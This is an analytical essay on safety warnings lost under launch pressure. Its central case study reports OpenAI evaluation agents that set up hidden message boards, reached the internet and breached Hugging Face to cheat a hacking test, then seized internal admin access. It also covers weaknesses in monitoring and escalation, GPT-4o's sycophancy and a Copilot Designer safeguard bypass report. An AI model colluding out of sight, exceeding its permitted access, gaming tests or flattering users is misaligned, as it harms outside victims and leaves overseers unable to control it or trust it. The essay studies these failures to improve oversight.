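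Software projects are a closer comparison because their managers also report to superiors who want to ship on time. Snow, Keil and Wallace surveyed project managers for *The Effects of Optimistic and Pessimistic Biasing on Software Project Status Reporting* (2007) and found bias in 60% of status reports. The bias was twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic, but some managers made their projects sound worse than they were, perhaps to win more time or money.

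Small understatements at each level can add up. Suppose a finding passes through four people between the tester and the chief executive, and each passes on its full severity 80% of the time. The chance that the chief executive hears the full severity is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. With two people, it would be 64%. To reach 90% with four people, each would have to pass on the full severity more than 97% of the time. The calculation assumes that the four act independently and that none restores what another left out. In practice, a worried engineer might go directly to the chief executive, or a softened first summary might influence how everyone after it describes the finding.

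### Challenger

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger is the best-studied case of a warning that did not reach the people in charge. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets because the joint's rubber seals, called O-rings, had failed in the cold weather.

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had raised the problem in a teleconference the evening before. They recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers asked for time to discuss it privately. During that discussion, one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then reversed its recommendation. According to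 the presidential commission that investigated the accident, the officials who gave final approval for the launch did not know that the engineers had objected.

The engineers' evidence was less clear that evening than it seems now. Gas had leaked past the seals on one earlier launch at 75°F, which appeared to count against their explanation. The commission later showed that including the flights with no damage in the comparison would have helped them. All four launches at 63°F or below had damaged seals, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

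Engineers and managers had also disagreed about the overall risk of flying. In an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with working engineers giving the higher estimates and management the lower ones.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA's managers had largely followed the agency's rules. She rejected the explanation that they had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. Over several years, engineers and managers had seen damage to the seals, analysed it, and judged it acceptable. Each safe return made the next case of damage look more normal, which Vaughan called the "normalization of deviance". Pressure to launch mattered mostly because it had become part of what people considered a reasonable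 decision.

NASA usually required contractors to show that a launch was safe, but that evening the engineers felt they had to prove it was unsafe. An AI company can reverse the burden of proof in the same way without noticing, particularly if several earlier models with similar findings caused no visible harm after release. Vaughan's account also implies that commercial pressure is harder to detect from documents, because people who have come to see a risk as normal will sincerely believe the reasons they record.

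### A login flaw at Microsoft

A closer precedent comes from the software industry. In *Microsoft Chose Profit Over Security and Left U.S. Government Vulnerable to Russian Hack, Whistleblower Says* (2024), Renee Dudley of ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, told the story of the whistleblower Andrew Harris, a security specialist who had joined Microsoft after working for the US Defense Department.

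In 2016 Harris was investigating how hackers had entered a large American technology company's cloud account while leaving almost no trace. He came to suspect a Microsoft product called Active Directory Federation Services, which let employees log in once to use nearly all of their employer's programs. The product proved a person's identity with a digitally signed token. An attacker who broke into the employer's own server could steal the signing key and forge a token for anyone. The attacker would then look like a legitimate employee to the cloud service.

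Harris took the problem to the Microsoft Security Response Center, the team that assesses reported flaws. The team decided the flaw did not need an urgent fix because an attacker would first have to get into the customer's own server. In the terms of the earlier example, the reviewers narrowed the finding's scope. Harris thought this missed the point, since the flaw could turn a break-in at one server into access to everything the customer kept in the cloud.

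Harris then went to the managers responsible for the product and proposed that Microsoft tell customers to switch off the single login temporarily, which would have made their employees log in a second time. According to Harris, the managers agreed that the problem was serious but not that they should act quickly. One objection was that a public warning would tip off hackers. Another, which Harris recalled hearing from a product leader, was that admitting the flaw could hurt Microsoft's chances of winning federal business when the government was about to spend heavily on cloud computing. The single login also helped Microsoft compete with a rival.

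Harris continued to warn some customers. The New York Police Department switched off the feature after hearing from him, so the temporary measure was practical for at least one large organisation. He left Microsoft in August 2020. A few months later, investigators uncovered the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian state hackers had entered many organisations through a tainted update to another company's software. Once inside, they used the weakness Harris had described to take data from federal agencies. ProPublica reported that the victims included the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons.

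Microsoft told ProPublica that protecting customers was always its highest priority. It said that its response team gave every case a thorough manual assessment, and that its view of this issue had gone through multiple reviews and "was aligned with the industry consensus". Some evidence supports that claim. CyberArk, a security company, publicly described the same technique in November 2017 and wrote that it did not rely on a vulnerability in Microsoft's product. The SolarWinds hackers also needed another way in first, as Microsoft's reviewers had said.

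The evidence for a commercial motive is largely Harris's memory of what managers told him. ProPublica supported his account with interviews with former colleagues, but Harris had since gone to work for CrowdStrike, a competitor of Microsoft. The technical objection could have been sincere, and also easier to accept because a major contract was at stake. The launch model would predict the same decision whether or not the objection was sincere, because warning customers would have put Microsoft's own sales at risk, while most of the damage from an attack would fall on its customers.

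### Why most downgrades could be right

Red teams are supposed to be suspicious, so they will report some problems that turn out to be minor. When severe problems are rare, even a good red team can raise more false alarms than real ones.

Suppose 5 of 100 findings are truly severe. The red team flags 90% of these as severe, which is 4.5 on average, and mistakenly flags 20% of the other 95, which is 19. Of the 23.5 flagged findings, 4.5 are severe, or about 19%. A manager who downgraded all of them without reading the evidence would be right in about 81% of cases.

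A record of many downgrades is therefore weak evidence that a company is suppressing bad news. The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common severe problems are. If 20 of the 100 findings were severe, the same red team would flag 18 of them and 16 of the others, and 53% of its flags would be correct. Companies do not usually publish the figures an outsider would need to work out which case is closer to the truth.

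False alarms can also do harm. In a 2013 alert on medical device alarms, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, reported that an estimated 85% to 99% of alarms needed no clinical action. It counted 80 deaths in alarm-related incidents over three and a half years. The most common contributing factor was alarm fatigue, in which staff stop responding because they hear so many alarms. Managers could likewise learn to ignore a red team that rates everything as severe.

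But the manager who downgrades everything also releases all 4.5 of the severe problems that the red team caught. It works much better to have an independent team retest the 23.5 flagged findings. If the retest is as accurate as the first test, it will confirm about 4 of the severe findings and 3.8 of the others, so a finding flagged both times has about a 52% chance of being severe. The company would then have around eight findings to investigate closely. The retest would miss about one severe finding in ten, and it takes time, which a team may not have just before a launch.

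Accuracy alone is also a poor way to judge a manager's decisions, because the two kinds of error can do very different amounts of harm. With the starting figures in the launch model, a delay would be better for society at any risk of disaster above 0.25%. A 19% chance that a finding is severe could be more than enough to justify a delay, depending on how likely a severe finding is to cause a disaster.

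### Releasing early and correcting in use

A manager may also have a reason to launch even when a finding is correct. Some problems are easier to find and fix once people are using a product, so a longer delay might not make the product much safer.

OpenAI calls its version of this approach "iterative deployment". Zvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes the company's explanation, which begins with its 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2, an early language model, over concerns about malicious use. At the time, OpenAI expected AI to change the world in one sudden step. If that were so, a company could practise for that moment only by treating weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need. OpenAI now expects a series of increasingly useful systems. On that view, a company makes each new system safe by studying how people use the one before it.

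Arithmetic supports part of this argument. If a model fails dangerously once in 5,000 attempts, a test with 200 attempts has about a 96% chance of missing the problem. With 10,000 similar attempts a day after launch, the failure would occur about twice a day. The company could notice it within days if it monitored the product well enough. Releasing the model to a small group first would reveal the problem more slowly but expose fewer people to it.

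Real users also do things testers would not think of. Bommasani and colleagues write that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm, and they recommend that policymakers collect reports of harm after release. This supports monitoring models in use, but it does not by itself justify releasing one with a known severe problem.

The approach works best when each failure is small, visible and reversible. A company can retrain a chatbot that gives rude answers, but it cannot take back instructions for a weapon once someone has copied them. A fix can also come too late if the harm takes months to appear.

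David Robinson, who had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, criticized the company's trial-and-error approach in an October 2026 essay for The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework and overseen safety reports for 12 launches, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). Robinson agreed that OpenAI had thrived this way, but wrote that the approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He added that the failures were growing in scale as the systems became more capable, citing the breach of Hugging Face.

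He argues first that repeated risks add up. If each launch had an independent 5% chance of a serious failure, a company with 12 launches would have a 46% chance of at least one failure. He also argues that later failures may be much worse. If better safeguards halved the probability of failure from one model to the next but the damage from a failure grew tenfold, the expected damage would still be five times as high. OpenAI's argument for learning from each system is strongest if the damage grows slowly enough for those lessons to offset it.

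Robinson wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one human error cannot cause a disaster. He wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. The comparison is limited because aviation became safe partly by learning from crashes, and because engineers understand a reactor far better than anyone understands a large AI model. Robinson could reply that poor understanding is a reason for more caution. He also warned that companies' methods for measuring how well a model matches human values are still coarse.

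The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports Robinson's view that new rules and laws would not be enough without a change in culture. He did not think that change would come from inside the company alone. He and his colleagues had been "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had the chance to consider big changes, and he called for stronger outside incentives for safety. In the launch model, such incentives would increase the company's own losses from causing harm. Lack of time would matter earlier, because staff would have less opportunity to investigate a finding before someone had to rate it.

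OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, answered that the company was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. "We pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down," he said. Bot Mutiny reports that he also listed changes OpenAI was making, including stronger security in its research and testing environments, more work with outside evaluators, and monitoring that could detect worrying behaviour earlier in training.

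OpenAI had accepted some delay by then. In August, *OpenAI needs to hit pause* (Albergotti, 2026) discussed the company's decision to slow work on its most advanced models over safety concerns. The News International reported that OpenAI had since withheld its latest model because of problems found in testing, and had stopped training its most advanced ones. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had also said that safety rather than business pressure must determine the company's pace, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

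These pauses are evidence against the claim that OpenAI always puts the launch date first. Robinson's main point could still be right, because a company can stop after a serious failure and yet have too little time to prevent the next one. However, the published accounts of his essay describe a general culture of haste and do not identify a particular finding that a manager downgraded to protect a launch.

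## The warnings inside OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach

Robinson described a general culture of haste. Before the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, OpenAI staff saw specific warning signs, but the company's internal tests of hacking ability continued. During those tests, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI models that work through long tasks using software tools) exchanged messages without permission, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for ways to cheat on the test.

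The known warnings were emails, one team's observations and automated alerts. None was a formal red-team finding with a severity rating, and whoever received them had to decide how serious they were. OpenAI has since begun to define severity levels for this kind of behaviour, which suggests it had no specific scale for it at the time.

### Two employees write to executives

Months before the breach, two employees emailed top executives to say they thought OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, which it needed to do to judge how capable the models were and to keep them secure. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures in response.

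Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman of the New York Times reported the warnings on 29 September 2026, more than two months after the breach. Other newspapers republished their article, including Business Standard (2026) and The Straits Times (2026), which both used the headline *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*.

Some parts of this account are better supported than others. The reporters viewed messages in which the employees set out their worries, so there is little reason to doubt that the warning existed. They give the executives' answer without naming a separate source, though it presumably came from the same exchange. The claim that nothing changed rests on the accounts of the employees, who spoke anonymously because OpenAI had not authorised them to discuss sensitive matters. They may not have known about every measure the company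 took.

It is also unclear which executives answered. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (Yang Liang, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times article, reports staff as saying that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily decisions on security, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved. This does not prove that Brockman or Stuckey received the emails.

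The reply about release dates also doesn't show how serious the executives thought the problem was. They may have considered the risk small, or real but worth taking.

### What staff saw between May and July

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published on 26 August, covers the following months. It traces the agents' unauthorised message board back to 12 May, when one agent left a note asking others for a missing file. The table lists the times people at OpenAI noticed something wrong before the breach, as well as the decision to restart the tests.

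| Date in 2026 | Who knew | How serious they judged it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI does not say | No change on record |
| 27 June | On-call staff investigated an alert from a security tool and traced it to a hacking test | They advised that the test did not need to stop | The test continued |
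| 5 July | Incident responders found that agents had taken administrator control of a shared software service | They treated it as a security incident | Staff took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the known weaknesses |
| 7 July | Whoever approved the restart; OpenAI gives no names | Safe enough to resume | Hacking tests began again |

The sighting in late May came more than six weeks before the breach. OpenAI has not identified the team or said whom the team told. On 5 July, nearly six weeks after the sighting, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant, according to OpenAI.

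The staff on call on 27 June had learned much the same thing. According to OpenAI, they linked the alert to agents that were using an improvised message board and moving through the internal network. Eight days later, the leaders still did not know the board existed. Unless OpenAI's description of the June alert includes details the company learned later, two separate groups of employees had seen the problem and neither group's observation reached the people in charge of the response.

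There are innocent explanations for this. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which asks models to attack software, so a security responder might expect it to set off alarms. Researchers also see models cheat all the time. OpenAI writes that every leading model does it, usually through simple shortcuts such as finding the answers on a public website. A team used to cheating, as NASA's engineers became used to damaged seals, could easily take a shared message board for one more example.

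OpenAI's related explanation is that misbehaviour by agents does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. An alignment researcher may see a model that has learned bad behaviour while a security engineer sees suspicious network traffic, and they may not realise that both are signs of the same incident.

The response on 5 July fits that explanation. Staff had found a software flaw, a familiar kind of problem, so they shut the service down the same day and reported the flaw to the software's maker the next day. Rebuilding the service cleared the message board only as a side effect. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter statement published with the technical report, the company did not yet understand what the board and the unintended internet access meant for containing its models. It had blocked the methods the agents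 had used so far without asking why they kept looking for new ones.

### The breach and its discovery

The restart on 7 July involved tens of thousands of agents or more, some of which ran for several days, according to the outside evaluator METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). By 8 July, agents had regained access to the internet and set up a new message board.

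OpenAI's models were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. They ran code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories and some internal data. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July and announced a security incident three days later, but it did not yet know that OpenAI's models were responsible.

OpenAI did not know it was involved either when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool raised an alert about OpenAI's internal systems, where agents were gaining administrator control of part of the company's cloud infrastructure. Sabin reports that the agents could read 956 stored secrets. While investigating the alert on 20 July, staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. They told Hugging Face that day, and OpenAI announced its involvement on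 21 July. State attorneys general later took an interest in the case, and Alabama's sent OpenAI a subpoena in August.

The alert that led OpenAI to the first intrusion came eight days after it happened and was about a different target. The victim had found and stopped the attack before OpenAI knew about it. This strongly supports the two employees' basic complaint, because a company that was properly monitoring its tests would not have needed eight days to notice the intrusion.

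OpenAI acted quickly once senior staff understood what had happened. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with the family of research models involved, except one little-used version, which it found six days later. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model. This showed that OpenAI was able to stop the work within days. Poor information may explain the earlier delay. Another possible explanation is that the company's incentives had changed, because after 21 July the public was watching and continuing would have been much more damaging.

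OpenAI also revised its public account over the following weeks. It disclosed that agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services, and said its upcoming model, Astra, was not involved. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such changes don't indicate bad reporting if each correction is dated, because readers can then see what the company knew and when.

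### What OpenAI admitted

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI writes that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a shorter statement of the same date, it writes that they "should have", which describes a mistake rather than a missed opportunity. OpenAI also names weaknesses in how it "responded to and escalated early warning signs" as a contributing cause of the incident in that statement.

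OpenAI's admissions are among the best evidence in the case because the company had access to all the records, was facing an investigation by at least one state, and had good reason not to exaggerate its own failings. The same incentives make its omissions harder to interpret. OpenAI does not explain whom the team told in late May, why the on-call staff let the test continue, or who approved the restart and what that person knew. The company says it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response. Its account of the events before the breach begins with the agents' behaviour in the spring and does not mention the two employees' emails.

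In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the commentator Zvi (2026) welcomed OpenAI's announced practical repairs but was disappointed by its lack of self-reflection, especially about decision making and safety culture. In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) stressed that the company had missed several chances to spot the activity since May. They found the details of the incident scary and the limits of the investigation "terrifying".

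As part of its repairs, OpenAI is writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a test or approve its restart. For the most severe alerts, it now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, the on-call staff had instead needed a reason to stop the test.

### What METR could and could not examine

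METR published its investigation on the same day as OpenAI's report. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts this with the earlier belief that only one or two agents were responsible.

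METR reached no conclusion about missed signals or internal escalation. Its agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions, nearly all about the agents: which models took part, what they did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The agreement left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of the company's internal investigation, its planned repairs and the incidents during training in May. The review period formally began on 26 June, but almost all the records METR studied dated from 7 July or later, after the warnings.

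METR did not check OpenAI's version of who knew what, though readers could easily assume it did because the two documents came out together and describe the same event. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and the agreement did not cover confirming the report's claims. For the period before the restart, the public has to rely on OpenAI's word and its employees' accounts.

According to a footnote in METR's report, several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. METR does not specify when the researchers learned this. If they knew in May, awareness of the problem went well beyond a single team, but they may have found out in July, when they went back through the records.

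METR had good access for the questions it had agreed to answer. OpenAI provided about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and METR estimates that it saw a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. It also interviewed nine researchers in some depth. When METR pointed out gaps in the first data sets, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied more. METR called the exercise an excellent precedent.

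METR also disclosed several limits of its investigation. The three investigators could not question the main model, which OpenAI had made inaccessible. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request data. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, although METR states that the report discloses any removal important to its conclusions. The investigators had far more material than they could read, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found errors in the model's work and could not rule out that it had been deceptive.

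METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000. It also acknowledged that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. The investigators stand by their conclusions. According to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, OpenAI later dismissed two employees who had worked on the investigation, including METR's technical contact.

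### Outside researchers and OpenAI's reply

The New York Times presented the emails as part of a pattern in which OpenAI did not put security first. Its sources were employees and independent security researchers. The researchers had found flaws in the company's defences. One set of flaws let them read OpenAI staff's internal communications, and others would have let them see the company's code and ChatGPT users' conversations. The researchers said OpenAI at first disregarded their reports.

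CBS News reported in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* that researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, had broken into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the security company Abundant Security, told the Times that OpenAI's security was about what you would expect from a research laboratory that had grown very quickly and cared more about beating its rivals than protecting its infrastructure.

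This is weaker evidence about internal reporting than the emails, because the flaws were in OpenAI's ordinary computer systems and outsiders reported them. Some outside reports are false alarms, so rejecting a valid report at first and then promptly fixing the flaw would be an ordinary mistake in sorting reports. Weeks of silence about a flaw that exposed customers' conversations would be much harder to excuse.

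OpenAI's spokesperson, Pusateri, disputed the general picture. According to Yang's summary, he said the company took every safety report and concern seriously, had internal channels for raising them, and acted immediately when outside researchers reported a flaw. The last claim contradicts the researchers' account, and dated correspondence could show who is right. Pusateri also conceded that OpenAI needed to improve its safety work faster as models became more capable.

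Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and frequent critic who now runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, blamed weak security and careless training. But he did not think other AI companies were much better. Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed cases in which their models escaped from a test environment and attacked other systems without the company's knowledge.

### Would better monitoring have stopped the breach?

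The employees were asking for better monitoring of models during tests. Before the breach, OpenAI already used automated monitors on many of its main training runs and on most internal use of its coding agents, but it now acknowledges that "these monitors did not run on the evaluations in this incident". The employees' request was therefore practical, since it meant extending an existing system.

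OpenAI estimates that if its current monitoring system had been running in July, it would have detected the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been enough time under the new 30-minute rule.

But there are two reasons to be cautious about this estimate. OpenAI tested its monitors on the incident after it knew what to look for, and it had improved them for its retrospective reviews so that they could better recognise this kind of behaviour. A system set up months earlier, when the employees wrote, might have missed some of this behaviour. OpenAI also has an interest in showing that its current system works, even though the claim amounts to admitting that the breach was preventable.

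A more serious problem is that staff can let a test continue after an alert. When a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, staff investigated it and decided to let the test run. To use invented numbers, suppose monitoring had a 90% chance of detecting the agents in time, and staff had a 50% chance of stopping the test once alerted. Monitoring would then have prevented the breach in 45% of cases (0.9 × 0.5). If a firm rule about pausing raised the second figure to 90%, the result would be 81%. The employees' proposal might therefore have failed without the escalation rules that OpenAI adopted after the breach.

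Monitors that read the agents' reasoning would have given staff much more information than the June alert did. That alert was about unusual network traffic, which could look harmless during a hacking test. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that they were attacking an outside company and that this was probably unauthorised. Anyone who read that would have found it hard to conclude that the test could continue.

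Other safeguards might have worked even better. In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same test. It had left such protections off to measure what the models could do without them. Monitoring does not affect that measurement, because staff can watch a model without making it less capable.

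Better monitoring would therefore probably have given OpenAI an earlier and clearer warning. Staff would still have had to act on it to prevent the breach, and their decision in June is a reason to doubt that they would have.

### Launch dates or underestimated capability?

Some critics see greed as the obvious motive. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, writes of a "greedy company" that made a bad choice, and predicts that the Times story will be the first exhibit in any lawsuit over harm caused by OpenAI's agents. The best evidence for this view is that executives answered employees' safety concern with a reply about the release schedule. Few documented cases at AI companies show safety concerns and release schedules so closely connected.

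But the answer explains only one of the decisions that led to the breach. Nobody has produced evidence that a launch date influenced the team that saw the message board in May, the on-call staff in June or the person who approved the restart in July. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. METR estimates that it accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, for the other 5%. OpenAI began training the prototype only in May or June, so the employees may have written their emails before it existed.

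Commercial pressure could still have had an indirect effect. OpenAI runs these tests partly to decide which safeguards a product needs before launch, and a team told to hurry with one model may well rush its tests of the next. Research prototypes also help a company build its future products. This is a plausible inference about how OpenAI works, but the documents do not establish it.

OpenAI says it underestimated its models. Pachocki gave this as the reason for not monitoring the main model, and the company writes in the technical report that its controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. By this account, the executives and the on-call staff made an honest mistake about what the agents could do.

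That mistake is harder to excuse given what others expected. *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (Barry, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, argues that expert assessments and hacking benchmarks had already suggested that leading models could carry out this kind of attack. OpenAI also had its own evidence by 5 July, when responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service, but it restarted the tests two days later.

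Barry's evidence is about ability, and a company can know that a model is able to hack and still be surprised when it does so unasked. The agents' willingness to work together against a company that had nothing to do with their task was much harder to predict from a benchmark score, but there were signs of it inside OpenAI. After the breach, OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply during a training run that contributed to the main model.

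The two explanations are also connected. The employees wanted better monitoring partly because it would reveal how capable the models were. If the executives turned them down to save time, the pressure to launch helped cause the underestimate. In the launch model, this is like a manager who declines to get a better estimate of the probability of harm and then relies on a low one. Pachocki's explanation could be completely sincere even if the schedule was the reason he lacked the information.

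The similar incidents at Google, Meta and Anthropic count against the idea that OpenAI's executives were unusually reckless. They do not settle the motive, because all four companies faced the same new capabilities and were racing one another. The record of the 7 July decision would be more direct evidence. If the person who approved the restart knew about the message board and cited a deadline, commercial pressure would be the better explanation for the breach. If that person believed that staff had found and fixed an ordinary software flaw, the main failure was that two groups of colleagues had seen more than that and the information had gone no further.

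## Other findings that met a launch date

Executives at OpenAI reportedly responded to the two employees' concern about monitoring by referring to the release schedule. Few other cases connect a safety concern to a deadline as directly, but several come close. The product went ahead in four of them: OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2024, an update to the same model in 2025, Microsoft's image generator Copilot Designer, and the humanoid robots of the start-up Figure AI. By contrast, OpenAI slowed one model, cancelled another and stopped training its most capable ones in August and September 2026.

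### GPT-4o's week of tests

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference began. Two months later, the Washington Post published *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test* (Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski, 2024). Three people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that some members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush the tests for catastrophic risk because OpenAI's leaders had already set the launch date. The company had invited staff to a launch party before those tests began.

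OpenAI denied cutting corners, though its spokesperson conceded that the launch had been stressful for staff. A representative of the preparedness team said that the tests had taken a single week and that this was enough time to complete them, but that the team was rethinking how it worked.

The two sides agree on most of the facts and disagree about whether a week was enough. OpenAI's safety report, published that August, partly supports the company. More than 100 outside red teamers had been working on the model since early March, so only the tests for catastrophic risk were compressed into a week. The report rated GPT-4o's ability to persuade people in writing slightly above the threshold for "medium", and the framework at the time allowed the release of models rated medium.

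The Wall Street Journal gave a harsher account in *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* (2024). Its sources said that safety staff worked 20-hour days without time to check their results, and that a later analysis found the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. If that analysis produced the medium rating in the safety report, the hurried tests underrated the risk but the decision to launch still followed the rules, which the executives could not have known on 13 May.

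Both newspapers relied on anonymous employees, but OpenAI confirmed the length of the tests. There is therefore good evidence of time pressure, but only weak evidence that it led to the release of a dangerous model.

### An update that felt "off"

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. One user posted a conversation in which ChatGPT praised a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

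Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automated test results were good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so managers had to weigh the testers' impressions against these positive results. They decided to launch, which OpenAI now calls the wrong decision.

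The trial with users was a poor way to judge the testers' concern because it measured whether people liked the answers. People often like flattery, so the fault that bothered the testers could have raised the score. OpenAI had also started training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI writes that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone. The New York Times reported a stronger warning in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). According to employees, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and set up an internal channel to discuss the problem. Employees also said people who tried this version were more likely to return each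 day.

If the newspaper's account is right, a metric with obvious commercial value conflicted with the specialists' judgement. This doesn't prove that managers put revenue first, because they could sincerely have read frequent return visits as a sign of a better product. Neither account mentions a deadline.

This is nevertheless the best-documented of the four launches. OpenAI itself described the warning, the decision and the mistake, and had little to gain by inventing them. It also promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was its testers' judgement.

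### Copilot Designer

Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, tested the company's image generator in his own time, though he was not on the team that built it. In December 2023 he reported what he believed was a way to bypass the safeguards of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind the product. Microsoft referred him to OpenAI, which said it had investigated immediately and found that his technique did not bypass its safety systems.

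Jones also complained about how the product responded to ordinary requests, as CNBC described in *Microsoft engineer warns company's AI tool creates violent, sexual images, ignores copyrights* (Field, 2024). The prompt "car accident", for example, could produce a sexualised picture of a woman beside a wrecked car. Jones asked Microsoft to withdraw the product until it had better safeguards, and in the meantime to change the app's age rating, which described it as suitable for everyone. He said the company acknowledged his concerns but would not take the product down.

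On 6 March 2024 he wrote to the head of the US Federal Trade Commission and to Microsoft's board. Microsoft replied that it had strong internal channels for investigating such problems and appreciated his testing. Two days later CNBC found that the product now refused several of the prompts he had complained about, though "car accident" still produced violent images.

The evidence for the second complaint is strong because CNBC's reporters reproduced the images themselves. The evidence for a commercial motive is weaker. Microsoft was competing hard to sell AI products, but no published message shows a manager citing that as the reason to keep this one available. A reviewer could also have judged that offensive pictures required better filters rather than a withdrawal.

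By his account, Jones had pressed Microsoft for three months, and the visible changes came within two days of his letters becoming public. Microsoft may have been preparing them already, but the timing suggests that publicity led it to give this finding higher priority.

### Figure AI's robots

The same problem arises with physical products. Robert Gruendel led product safety at Figure AI, which builds humanoid robots, until the company dismissed him in September 2025. He sued in federal court in California that November.

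According to his complaint, Gruendel warned Figure's chief executive and chief engineer that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He also described a malfunction in which a robot cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. He alleges that Figure showed investors a safety plan, then gutted it the same month they completed their investment. The funding round valued Figure at $39 billion. Figure says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations are false.

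The alleged pressure in this case came more from a funding round than from a launch. Figure introduced a new home robot in October 2025, the month after Gruendel left, and presented its soft covering as a safety feature. The covering could be a reasonable response to a warning about hard collisions, but it would not correct a fault in the software that controls a robot's arms.

A complaint sets out one side's case, and the plaintiff has a direct interest in the outcome. Test records, repair records and video could confirm or refute the skull and refrigerator claims. The claim about motive depends more on who wrote what to whom while the investors were completing the deal.

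### Astra in August 2026

OpenAI's August decision began with a formal test result, which led the company to announce on 7 August that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal.

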